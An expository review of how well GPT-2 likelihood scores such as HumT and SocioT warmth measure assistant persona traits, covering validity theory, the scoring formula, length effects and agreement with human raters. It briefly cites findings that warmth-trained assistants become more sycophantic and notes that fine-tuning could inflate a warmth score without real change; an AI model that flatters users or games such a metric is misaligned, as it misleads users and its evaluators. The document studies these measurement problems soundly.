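# Validity of language-model likelihood scores for assistant persona traits

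## What is being measured, and what would make the measurement valid

A likelihood trait score automatically measures the impression a text gives, such as how warm it sounds or how much status its speaker seems to have. To compute one, a researcher uses a fixed language model, such as GPT-2 (a small model that OpenAI released in 2019), to find the probability of the text after a phrase such as "The friend said" and the probability of the same text after a phrase such as "The dictator said". The score is the log of the ratio of these probabilities. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced several such scores, with HumT measuring human-like tone and the SocioT family measuring warmth, social closeness, status and gender.

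The scores appeal to people who retrain AI assistants to change their manner. To make an assistant sound warmer, for example, a developer can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a few thousand example responses in a warmer style. This adjusts the model's internal numbers until its own responses resemble the examples. When fine-tuning targets how a model responds, more than what information it gives, developers increasingly call it persona training or character training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) distinguishes it from role-play, in which a model takes on the identity of a particular person or a role such as tutor. After persona training, the assistant is still recognisably an AI assistant, but warmer, more formal or more direct.

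The developer then has to find out whether the training worked. A few sample responses aren't enough, because an assistant may become warmer when discussing a birthday but not a tax form. Human ratings are the obvious check, but a broad test requires many of them. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 1,500 prompts to five models, each at several stages of training, which comes to roughly 60,000 responses. Having five people rate each response would require about 300,000 judgments. They used the SocioT warmth score to track the training and human raters for a separate check.

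### How a text gets a probability

GPT-2 handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any string of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The product shrinks fast as the text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

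A text's probability alone can't be used to judge its tone, because a text can be improbable just because it is long or contains a rare word like "Lilongwe". The likelihood score therefore compares the probability of the same text after two different openings. Suppose the response is "Hey, good luck tomorrow!" and, using invented numbers, "Hey" has a probability of 0.02 after "The friend said" and 0.002 after "The dictator said". That token adds log(0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 2.3 to the log ratio. If "tomorrow" is equally probable after both openings, it adds nothing. The effects of length and rare words largely cancel, but a word that friends use more than dictators because of what they talk about still raises the log ratio.

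All of these probabilities come from patterns in the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores therefore reflect the norms of American English.

### Warmth, formality and deference

Warmth has the firmest definition of the traits that developers might train for. It comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that says people judge each other by warmth (perceived intent) and competence (perceived ability). *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, lists friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, defining a model as warm to the degree that its outputs lead users to infer positive intent.

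On that definition, warmth depends on readers, but the score is computed only from a text and GPT-2, so the two can disagree. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to choose between more and less human-like responses, one participant complained that the AI was "patronizing" and pretended to care about things it could not care about. The more human-like wording apparently struck this person as insincere, and sincerity is part of warmth.

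Likelihood scores also combine evidence about warmth differently from the way people do. Fiske and colleagues report that one mean act can destroy the presumption that somebody is warm, while people attribute a kind act by somebody they think is cold to circumstances. A log probability is a sum with no such asymmetry built in, so ten friendly phrases can outweigh one contemptuous one. The evidence from Fiske and colleagues is about people judging people, though, and readers of chatbot responses may be more or less forgiving.

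Warmth may also combine two traits, trust and sociability. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, collected separate ratings of each for 1,633 pairings of a sentence with a person or group. One post, about religious people, asks believers to leave so that the meeting can continue for the grown-ups. It was rated neutral on trust and at the very bottom of the scale on sociability. These ratings concern the people a post is about, not its writer's manner, so they apply only loosely to assistants. Still, an assistant could become chattier without seeming more trustworthy, and a single warmth score would not separate sociability from trust.

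Formality is a property of style. Pavlick and Tetreault, in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, illustrate it with two sentences that make the same point: "Those recommendations were unsolicited and undesirable" and "that's the stupidest suggestion EVER". Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*, argue that it is the most important dimension of variation between registers, the varieties of language that suit different situations. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Some tie formality to the situation (how well the speakers know each other, how much knowledge they share), and others to surface features such as slang and bad grammar. Pavlick and Tetreault adopted neither approach and asked people to rate formality by instinct on a seven-point scale.

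SocioT has no formality score. Its most similar score is the one for social closeness, since Cheng and colleagues note that formal language can signal unfamiliarity. But a letter of condolence can be both formal and close, so treating low closeness as high formality requires an added assumption.

Deference means placing oneself below the other speaker. The reference entry *Deference* describes it as submissive behaviour by the subordinate in an unequal relationship, and adds that a deferential performance need not imply deferential attitudes. This suits the study of assistants, where we can observe the performance in text. The available score is the one for status, which compares verbs such as "commanded" and "demanded" with "pleaded", "mentioned" and "asked". Cheng and colleagues built it to capture social status, which they chose because they could not separate competence from the topic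 of the prompt. Low status is at best a rough proxy for deference, because someone who "mentioned" a thing has not placed themselves below anyone, and people of high status can also defer, as a general might to a surgeon.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists faced this kind of problem with tests of anxiety and creativity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls the attribute behind a test score a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that attribute, and it becomes an issue whenever no single outside measure is good enough to define the attribute.

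Their everyday example is the thermometer. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others. The expansion of mercury turned out to agree with touch, even though a column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. Different observers also read the same value from the column, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, touch was no longer the standard, and people would not reject a thermometer because its reading differed from how hot something felt.

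A thermometer can be checked against people's sense of heat and then trusted over it, because heat is in the object. Warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues define it, is in what users infer, so a warmth score can't overrule readers in general, even if it was first checked against human ratings. A score might still reasonably cast doubt on a particular panel of raters, who can be careless or unlike the assistant's real users.

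Cronbach and Meehl give another example that is even more similar to fine-tuning. Coaching can raise a pupil's test score. If the pupil's schoolwork also improves, the test can still be considered a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of it. Fine-tuning could similarly raise an assistant's warmth score without making the assistant warmer, by filling its responses with phrases that GPT-2 associates with friends while leaving readers no more convinced of its good intent.

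Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call for two kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait, such as a likelihood score and human ratings of warmth. Discriminant evidence is a sign that the measure does not merely track something else, so a test can fail if it agrees too closely with tests of other traits.

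Every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty, both rated by their peers, correlated at 0.74. Courtesy as rated by peers and courtesy as measured by a word-association test correlated at 0.13. The high correlation came mostly from using the same method for both traits. The SocioT scores also share a method, since all of them compare GPT-2 probabilities after different speaker phrases, so a correlation between the warmth and closeness scores could come from the traits or from the method. To tell which, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

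Reliability is a weaker property than validity. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A fixed model gives the same text practically the same likelihood score every time, but this repeatability is not evidence that the scores measure warmth.

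Human ratings are not fully reliable, which limits how closely a score can be expected to agree with them. Pavlick and Tetreault averaged five people's formality ratings for each sentence. The reliability of those averages, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for emails and only 0.39 for news. By a standard result of test theory, a score's correlation with such ratings should not exceed the square root of their reliability, which is about 0.91 for emails and 0.62 for news. Agreement also varied by language in *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a paper on informal style, where human raters' formality judgments correlated at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew. Ayesh and colleagues randomly split their raters into halves and found that the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability. A modest correlation between a warmth score and human ratings may therefore partly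 reflect unreliable ratings.

Validity also comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity suggests that at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity. Together, these figures put the share that reflects creativity between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test "valid".

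### Four claims of rising strength

How much validity a developer needs depends on what the developer wants to say. A higher average warmth score after fine-tuning might be offered in support of any of these:

1. Averaged over many responses, the new version is warmer than the old one (the direction claim).
2. This response is warmer than that one (the ranking claim).
3. The new version is warmer by a known amount (the size claim).
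4. The change is in warmth and in no other trait (the specificity claim).

The direction claim requires the least evidence: both versions answer the same prompts, their average scores differ by more than chance would produce, and human readers of a sample agree about which version is warmer. The score can be poor on single responses because averaging reduces random errors. Over 1,500 responses, the error of the mean is about a thirty-ninth of the typical error on one response. Averaging does not reduce errors that come from the fine-tuning itself. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote shorter responses than the originals, so if a score were sensitive to length, the same bias would affect the whole set.

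That averaging does not support the ranking claim. A score that picks the warmer of two responses 60% of the time would be right about roughly 900 of 1,500 pairs, which is enough to get the overall direction right, but it would still misrank two pairs in five. Ayesh and colleagues make a similar distinction for word lists, which work well for trends across large collections but much less well for single sentences. The right evidence for the ranking claim is readers' choices between two responses, preferably matched pairs that answer the same question with the same content and differ in the trait. Pavlick and Tetreault created similar pairs for formality by having people rewrite 1,000 informal sentences in a more formal style.

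The size claim requires the score's scale to match the warmth that readers perceive. A rise of 0.1 in the log ratio means that the ratio of the two probabilities in GPT-2 grew by about 10.5%. The difference readers notice for that same rise may depend on whether the assistant began cold or already friendly, and on whether the subject is grief or spreadsheets. Unless graded human ratings across such cases show that equal steps in the score go with equal steps in perceived warmth, "twice as large a shift" describes only GPT-2's probabilities.

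The specificity claim needs discriminant evidence, and warmth training makes this hard to get. Ibrahim and colleagues' training examples were meant to combine more empathy, more inclusive pronouns, more validating language and a more informal register. A rise in the warmth score after such training could come from the informality alone. To rule that out, a developer would need to measure formality and deference as well as warmth, each by at least two methods, such as likelihood scores and human ratings. Campbell and Fiske would then expect the warmth score to agree better with human ratings of warmth than with the likelihood scores for other traits. They concede that measures in psychology usually fail this requirement. A score could meet it and still lack a meaningful unit, so the last two claims are only loosely ordered.

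## How a likelihood score is computed and what the formula implies

### Forerunners

Before HumT, researchers used language models to measure how a text portrays the people or things it mentions. Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained to predict a missing word from the words around it, so their predictions depend on what kind of thing the sentence seems to be about. Cheng and colleagues trace HumT to two measures built on such models, one by Card and colleagues (2022) and one called AnthroScore (2024), which measures how far a text treats something non-human, such as a machine, as if it were human.

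Cheng explains AnthroScore in *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism* with the phrase "The AI understands". A researcher blanks out "The AI" and uses RoBERTa to find the probability that the blank is "he" or "she" and the probability that it is "it". AnthroScore is the log of the ratio of the first probability to the second. At 0 the human and non-human pronouns are equally probable, and at 1 the human ones are e times (about 2.7 times) as probable. A warning that large language models don't actually think and sometimes make things up scored high, at 1.9. It denies that models think, but thinking is something people usually do. A sentence beginning "Our approach delivers forecast improvements" scored −5.5.

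AnthroScore only works if the text mentions the machine, and many assistant responses don't. For example, "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" doesn't refer to the assistant that wrote it. HumT therefore compares possible speakers of the text, whatever the text is about. It also uses GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa. Finally, it uses the probability of a whole text instead of one word, and this change affects how the scores should be read.

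### The procedure

To score a response on a trait, Cheng and colleagues take these steps:

1. Cut the response to its first 300 characters.
2. Put each of the trait's speaker phrases in front of it, to make strings such as "He said Hello!"
3. Use GPT-2 to compute the probability of each whole string, phrase included. Do this 100 times and take the average.
4. Add up the probabilities for the phrases at the high end of the trait, and separately for those at the low end.
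5. Divide the high total by the low total and take the natural log.

In symbols, for a text s:

T(s) = log [P₊(s) / P₋(s)], where P₊(s) = (1/100) Σᵢ Σ_w P(w + s)

Here w runs over the phrases at the high end, i counts the repeated runs, and P₋ is the same sum for the low end. HumT and the four SocioT scores share this formula and differ only in their prefix sets. Each set is a phrase with a blank and the words that fill it:

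| Score | Phrase | Words at the high end | Words at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumT | ___ said | He, She | It |
| Gender (high is feminine) | ___ said | She | He |
| Warmth | The ___ said | friend, lover, mentor, idol | stranger, enemy, examiner, dictator |
| Social closeness | My ___ said (high end); The ___ said (low end) | friend, partner, girlfriend, boyfriend, husband, wife | stranger |
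| Status | He ___ | commanded, proclaimed, demanded | pleaded, mentioned, asked |

The HumT score is above zero for "Hello!" and below zero for a string of computer code. The method takes little compute. Cheng and colleagues scored a dataset of up to 100,000 texts in less than ten hours on a single graphics processor.

They cut responses at 300 characters to avoid problems with tokenization, which they don't specify, and because they consider 300 characters enough to judge tone. GPT-2 can handle more than ten times as much text. Three hundred characters is about 50 words, which covers only the opening of a typical assistant response. The preprint of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes a warmth-trained model's response to a question about the side effects of a heart drug. The first 224 characters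 sympathise with the user about work and a husband's health, and the 300-character cut falls in the next sentence, before the response has named any side effects. A warmth score for this response would therefore mostly measure its opening sympathy, and an assistant that put the same sympathy at the end would get no credit for it.

A smaller uncertainty is whether the scored text is in quotation marks. The printed formula joins the phrase directly to the text, as in "He said Hello!", whereas Cheng shows the text inside quotation marks. Without them, "She said" often introduces reported speech ("She said she was tired"), so a response that begins with "I" is probably a less natural continuation. The effect should be similar for "He said" and "It said", but it may not be equal.

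### Choosing the phrases

Cheng and colleagues first used BERT to find the most probable speakers of assistant outputs. They put a blank speaker before each output ("___ said", followed by the output) and kept the fifteen most probable words for the blank. They then grouped the 200 most frequent words into clusters. Many were occupations, because BERT's predictions depended on the topic of the output, so a medical answer suggested a doctor however it was phrased.

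For social closeness, they picked common speakers at different distances from the listener. For warmth, they paired common warm speakers with cold ones who might talk about similar things, such as "idol" with "dictator". This didn't work for status, because high-status and low-status speakers mostly had different jobs. Instead, they kept the speaker fixed as "He" and varied the verb, using a list of high-power and low-power verbs by Sap and colleagues (2017). "Demanded" and "asked", for instance, are close in meaning but differ in power.

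To measure human-like tone, Cheng and colleagues use phrases with pronouns. They also tried "human", "robot", "machine", "AI", "book" and "the wise one", but dropped them all because, they explain, such words have too many connotations. For example, a text that resembles what "the robot said" may resemble the speech of robots in science fiction, who are often chatty. Pronouns are much more common and have fewer connotations. Cheng and colleagues also link them to an old distinction in linguistics between speech, which tends to be intimate and emotional, and writing, which tends to be abstract and impersonal.

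The stated evidence for dropping the words is that each correlated with HumT at only about −0.08. This shows that the choice of phrase matters a great deal, but not that the pronouns are the better choice, because the correlation is with HumT itself. Oddly, even "human" is almost unrelated to a score for human-likeness, perhaps because "the human said" is an unusual phrase that appears mainly in fiction about aliens. Comparing both versions with human ratings would be a fairer test.

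Cheng and colleagues found that removing single phrases or pairs of phrases from their final sets did not affect their results. The scores therefore seem robust to small changes in a set, but not to a change in the kind of word it contains.

### Evidence about who is speaking

To see what the formula measures, take one phrase from each end, "The friend said" (F) and "The dictator said" (D). The probability of a phrase and a text together is the probability of the phrase times the probability of the text given the phrase. The score therefore splits into two terms:

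T(s) = log [P(F) / P(D)] + log [P(s | F) / P(s | D)]

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the odds that one speaker rather than the other produced the text:

P(F | s) / P(D | s) = [P(F) / P(D)] × [P(s | F) / P(s | D)]

T(s) is the log of the right-hand side. The score is therefore the log odds, under GPT-2, that the text followed "The friend said" rather than "The dictator said", assuming it followed one of them. The ratio P(s | F) / P(s | D) is the text's contribution to those odds.

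This makes the warmth score a measure of resemblance to what friends, lovers, mentors and idols say in GPT-2's training data. It tracks warmth to the extent that these people say warm things and the cold speakers don't, but it also depends on topic. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" scores above zero for warmth, and "This election used FPTP" (first past the post, a voting system) scores below zero. Neither sentence is warm or cold towards the reader, but the first is the kind of thing friends talk about.

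The status score has a similar problem with grammar. "What is cryptography?" and "How do you manage your time?" both get low status scores, while "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" gets a high one, because a question naturally follows "He asked" and an instruction naturally follows "He commanded". Cheng and colleagues also found that question marks were among the features most strongly associated with low status scores. An assistant that learned to ask more clarifying questions would therefore probably score lower on status, even if it had not become more deferential.

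The odds also cover only the speakers on the list. The real speaker is an AI assistant, which is neither a friend nor a dictator, and GPT-2 dates from before such assistants were common. A Python function is unlikely to follow either "He said" or "It said", but its score can still be large because the score is a ratio of the two probabilities.

### The phrase's own probability

The term log [P(F) / P(D)] reflects how common the two phrases are and doesn't depend on the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2 makes one phrase 7.4 times as probable as the other. The log of 7.4 is about 2, so the term shifts every text's score about 2 nats toward the more probable phrase (a nat is one unit on the natural log scale).

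Under the formula as printed, this constant cancels when a developer subtracts one score from another. If an assistant's average rises from 3 to 4 after fine-tuning, the rise is 1 whatever the constant is. But the constant can change the sign of a score. If "The friend said" is the more common phrase, a text can score above zero even though it is more typical of the dictator than of the friend. Zero is therefore not a natural neutral point between warm and cold, although Cheng and colleagues found that a score's sign tended to match their human raters' labels.

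Their plotted gender scores range from about −0.4 to 0.1. Most of that range is negative, which could be because "He said" is more common on the web or because the texts sound masculine.

Adding up probabilities within each set is also a problem, because the probabilities of whole texts differ so much that the largest usually makes up most of the total. Suppose a 60-token response has log probabilities of −180 after "The friend said", −183 with "mentor", −186 with "lover" and −187 with "idol". These values are close together for whole texts, but "friend" still supplies about 95% of the total. The score therefore mainly compares the most probable warm speaker with the most probable cold one. For a love letter, those might be the lover and the stranger, and for a chemistry lesson, the mentor and the examiner. The scores of two responses could then come from different comparisons, and the careful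 pairing of "idol" with "dictator" would rarely affect them.

### Whole text or average per token

But the published numbers don't fit the printed formula. Cheng and colleagues plot the log probabilities that go into HumT on axes that run from −10 to 0. Three hundred characters of English is roughly 60 to 75 tokens, so at a typical log probability of about −3 per token, the total should be near −200. The plotted values look much more like averages per token.

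The size of the scores also suggests that they are averaged per token. In the comparison with human raters, HumT runs from about −0.2 to 0.3. If GPT-2 made a single word such as "Hey" ten times as probable after "She said" as after "It said", that word alone would add 2.3 to an unaveraged score. Scores this small for texts of this length would be very surprising without averaging. A write-up could easily omit this step, because Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library many researchers use to run GPT-2, returns a per-token average by default when it computes a text's loss (its negative log probability).

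The sum over phrases is doubtful too. Social closeness has six phrases at the high end and one at the low end, so if all seven were equally probable with a given text, summing would give a score of log 6, or about 1.8. The plotted closeness scores range from about −0.1 to 0.5, so Cheng and colleagues most likely averaged over the phrases in each set as well as over tokens.

If so, the problem of one phrase outweighing the others largely goes away. Dividing the invented log probabilities above by 63 tokens (60 for the response and 3 for the phrase) gives values between −2.86 and −2.97, so each of the four warm speakers supplies between 24% and 27% of the total. This would also help explain why removing a phrase made no difference to the results. But averaging per token makes scores depend on length.

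### Short and long responses

With one phrase at each end, both of the same length, the averaged score is

T(s) = (c + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / (k + m)

where c is the constant from the phrases' own probabilities, k is the number of tokens in the phrase, m is the number in the text, and each d is the difference that one token of the text makes. Because the constant is now divided by the total length, it no longer cancels between texts of different lengths.

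The following example is illustrative. Let the constant be 2 nats and the phrase 3 tokens long, and suppose the text itself is equally probable after both phrases, so that every d is zero:

| Length of response | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 2 / (3 + 5) | 0.25 |
| 60 tokens | 2 / (3 + 60) | about 0.03 |

Neither response contains evidence of warmth, but the short one scores about eight times as high. If the cold phrase were more common, the constant would be negative and the short response would look colder.

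Real differences in the text also shrink as responses get longer. A friendly "Hey" contributing 2.3 nats, followed by neutral words, adds 0.29 to the score of a 5-token response and 0.04 to that of a 60-token one. Some dilution is reasonable, since one friendly word in a long technical answer doesn't make the whole answer friendly, but the score is probably diluted more than that justifies. After a text opens with "Hey, mate", GPT-2 gives further casual language a higher probability whether the speaker phrase was "The friend said" or "The dictator said". Later friendly phrases should therefore add less to the score than the first, even if each one makes the response seem warmer to a reader.

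Cutting responses at 300 characters limits the effect of length on the score. Ibrahim and colleagues report that responses averaged 734 characters for their warm models and 877 for the original models. Most responses in both groups were probably longer than 300 characters, so GPT-2 would have scored openings of about equal length. Responses shorter than the cut can still shift the average. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles the share of 20-token responses from 10% to 20%, and the rest stay at 60 tokens. With the same 2-nat constant and no change in tone, the average score would rise by about 0.006.

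That is a small amount, but so are some of the reported differences. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in five datasets. The gap in average HumT was about 0.04 in PRISM and about 0.01 to 0.02 in the other four. People in such comparisons often prefer longer answers, so length could account for part of a gap that small.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' findings fit a length effect. Longer texts tended to have lower scores for human-like tone and closeness and higher scores for status. Dilution would produce this if "He said" is more common than "It said", "My friend said" is more common than "The stranger said", and "He asked" is more common than "He commanded", all of which seem likely. But longer texts also scored as less feminine. Dilution alone should have pushed the gender score up towards zero, because "He said" is presumably more common than "She said". Length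 is probably only part of the explanation, since longer texts also tend to be more analytical and impersonal.

A developer can remove the constant by scoring only the text that follows the phrase. Real differences would still be diluted, but the developer can control this by comparing only responses that reach the 300-character cut. Short responses such as greetings would then need a separate comparison.

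### Reading a score of 0.08

Averaging also changes what a score means. In PRISM, the mean HumT was 0.08 for the responses people rejected and 0.04 for the ones they preferred. Cheng and colleagues exponentiate these means to get 1.08 and 1.04, which they interpret as how many times more likely the responses are to seem human-like than not. They conclude that the preferred responses are 4% less human-like.

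The same reading is correct for AnthroScore, which concerns the probability of a single missing word. It would also be correct for the HumT formula as printed, at least as a statement about GPT-2's odds. But if the scores are averages per token, 1.08 is the typical ratio for each token, and the odds for the whole text are the product of those ratios. "He said" adds 2 tokens, so a 60-token response becomes a 62-token string. A score of 0.08 then means a total of 62 × 0.08 ≈ 5 nats, or odds of about 140 to 1, and a score of 0.04 means odds of about 12 to 1. For a 5-token response, a score of 0.08 means odds of only about 1.75 to 1.

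The difference between the preferred and rejected responses is 4% per token, or a factor of twelve over the whole text. Neither figure estimates how much more human-like the preferred responses would seem to a reader. The 4% probably makes the difference sound too small, and the factor of twelve probably makes it sound too large, because GPT-2's odds build up over many slight differences that a reader might never notice.

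The same goes for a rise of 0.1 in a warmth score after fine-tuning. If the score is an average, the odds grow by 10.5% per token, not by 10.5% for the whole response. Ibrahim and colleagues rescale their warmth scores to run from 0 to 1, so their graph shows that warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, but not how large the rise was in nats.

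### The 100 repeated runs

Cheng and colleagues say they compute each probability 100 times to account for noise, but they don't say where the noise comes from. There should be almost none, because GPT-2 doesn't pick words at random when it scores a text. Repeated results can differ only by tiny rounding errors that depend on the hardware.

One possible source of variation between runs is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in a network on each pass. Software normally disables dropout outside training, but if a researcher left it on, every run would give a different probability. Averaging 100 runs would then reduce the noise to about a tenth of its single-run size. If dropout was off, the 100 runs gave practically the same probability, and one would have been enough.

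Ibrahim and colleagues describe the 100 runs as bootstrap sampling and say that they carried the resulting standard errors through to their final warmth scores. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from a set of data, such as the 1,500 responses. Running GPT-2 again on the same response is not a bootstrap, and it doesn't show how much warmth varies between responses. A developer needs to know that variation to judge whether a change in the average is more than chance. The journal version does give error bars based on the spread across the 1,500 responses.

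### "My friend" or "The friend"

It is also unclear exactly which phrases the warmth study used. In the main text of the 2025 preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues contrast "The friend said" with "The stranger said". In the methods section, the warm phrases are "My friend said" and the same with "lover", "mentor" and "idol", while the cold phrases still begin with "The". They say they followed the original implementation, but in Cheng and colleagues' table, both the warm and cold phrases begin with "The", and only the social closeness phrases contrast "My" with "The". The main text of the 2026 journal version mentions friends and mentors, and strangers and examiners, but doesn't give full phrases.

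The "My" may just be a slip in the write-up, since the closeness and warmth phrases are in neighbouring rows of the original table. If the study did use "My", its score would differ somewhat from the one Cheng and colleagues checked against human raters. "My friend said" is used in personal stories, where the writer knows the speaker. "The friend said" is more typical of news reports, where the friend is often an unnamed source talking about somebody else. Comparing "My friend" with "The stranger" would therefore measure personal storytelling as well as warmth, and the score would probably behave more like the closeness score. The constant would also change, because "My friend said" is almost certainly more common.

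The study's main use of the score would still be valid. Ibrahim and colleagues presumably scored every version of each model with the same phrases, so the rise during training is real on whichever scale they used, and they also collected human ratings. But readers could not compare their scores with those of Cheng and colleagues or rely on the earlier validation. Scoring the same 1,500 responses with both sets of phrases would show how much the difference matters, and it would take at most a few hours on one graphics processor.

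## Agreement with human raters

### The original validation

Before using their scores, Cheng and colleagues compared them with human judgments. Four raters each labelled 600 texts, 120 for each of the five traits. For each trait, half the texts were outputs from AI assistants and half came from C4, a collection of web text that developers use to train language models. The researchers sorted the texts into bands by score, from low to high, and sampled randomly from each band.

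The raters were students with expertise in language technology who were working on closely related research. For each text, they had to choose which of two sources it seemed more likely to come from, such as a human-like or a non-human-like entity. The majority choice became the text's label. Four raters can split evenly, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they settled ties.

They measured agreement between the raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. They report it only in ranges:

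| Score | Kappa | t-test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumT | above 0.6 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Social closeness | above 0.6 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Warmth | above 0.4 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Gender | above 0.4 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.006 (web), 0.001 (assistants) |
| Status | above 0.4 (assistants), "fair" (web) | p < 0.001 (web), p < 0.01 (assistants) | p = 0.014 |

"Fair" conventionally means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.4. The t-test compares the average scores of texts that raters gave opposite labels, for example warm and cold. The chi-squared test checks whether the sign of a text's score is associated with its label.

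Every test was significant, but p values don't measure the strength of a relationship. Effect sizes do, and the smallest that Cheng and colleagues report for any trait was 0.78, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.78 times the typical spread of scores within a group. This was probably for status in assistant outputs, which had the weakest t-test result. With 60 texts, a p value below 0.001 requires an effect size of about 0.9, so warmth's effect size was at least that large. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.9 means that a random warm text outscores a random cold one about 74% of the time.

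The sign of a score is a rougher guide to the human raters' labels. For status, a p value of 0.014 in a sample of 60 implies that the sign matched the label for about two-thirds of the texts, assuming that signs and labels were both evenly split. For warmth, the same calculation gives at least 71%.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated that 27 texts per group are enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.78. Every test found an effect, so the sample size matters less than what caused the effect.

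### What the labels leave open

Topic may explain why the scores agree with human ratings. The texts on Cheng and colleagues' rating form include a Python program for the game Hangman, a list of Nintendo games, a paragraph on quantum mechanics and "Hello! How can I assist you today?" A rater can tell the greeting from the program without thinking about tone. On the gender form, the ticked answer is "feminine person" for the title "The Chronicles of Narnia" and "masculine person" for the Hangman program. If people and GPT-2 associate the same topics with the same kinds of speaker, their judgments will agree, but this is weak evidence that they would also agree about two answers to the same question, which is the case that matters to a developer who gives the same prompts to two versions of an assistant.

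Stratified sampling may also have made the scores look better than they are. Cheng and colleagues don't describe their bands. If each band covered an equal share of the score's range, extreme texts would be much more common in the sample than in a random one, and these are the easiest to label. If this made the spread of scores 1.5 times as large as in ordinary texts, an effect of 0.9 in the sample would correspond to about 0.6 in ordinary texts, and the 74% would fall to about 66%. If each band instead held an equal share of the texts, there would be little or no inflation.

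The labels were also yes-or-no. They can show that warm texts score higher than cold ones on average, but not whether readers find a text scoring 0.2 warmer than one scoring 0.1, or by how much. Cheng and colleagues do not report a correlation with graded ratings. The study therefore can't support a claim about the size of a persona shift.

Several texts on the form stop mid-word or mid-sentence at about 300 characters, so the raters evidently judged the same openings that GPT-2 scored. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether an opening's score matches the impression given by the whole response.

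The raters judged who a text was likely to come from, which is close to what the formula computes but different from whether users infer good intent. The raters' familiarity with the project could also have brought their answers closer to the scores. Cheng and colleagues see this familiarity as an advantage because they wanted to capture dominant social perceptions, but four students in one field are a narrow sample for that purpose.

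The study is still reasonable evidence that average scores differ between warm and cold texts across varied material. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on the study when they called SocioT warmth "a previously validated warmth metric".

Some informal evidence suggests that people can notice differences in HumT between responses to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to score lower on HumT and showed people its responses beside those of the original model, using 500 prompts for which the scores differed by more than 0.02. Some participants described the original's responses as "friendly", "personable" and "casual", and one complained of "bestie vibes". But the comments were selected and concern HumT, and nobody rated the warmth of both responses.

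### Two responses to the same question

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what developers do. They wrote their own automatic empathy evaluators and needed a benchmark to compare them with existing measures, including SocioT warmth.

The benchmark contains everyday questions with no single right answer, such as one from somebody who has packed all the forks before eating a takeaway, and verifiable questions with one right answer, such as how many flowers a gardener has planted. The published percentages imply 200 everyday questions and 100 verifiable ones. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic response and a non-empathetic one with similar content, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral response.

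Three to five people rated the empathy of each response from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues took the median. They then checked how often each automatic measure put a pair of responses in the same order as the human medians. The results, as percentages of pairs, were:

| Comparison | Questions | SocioT warmth | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic and non-empathetic | Everyday | 43.0 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
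| | Verifiable | 66.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| | All | 50.7 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
| Empathetic and short neutral | Everyday | 6.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| | Verifiable | 22.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| | All | 11.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Average of both comparisons | Everyday | 24.8 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| | Verifiable | 44.0 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| | All | 31.2 | 77.9 | 79.7 |

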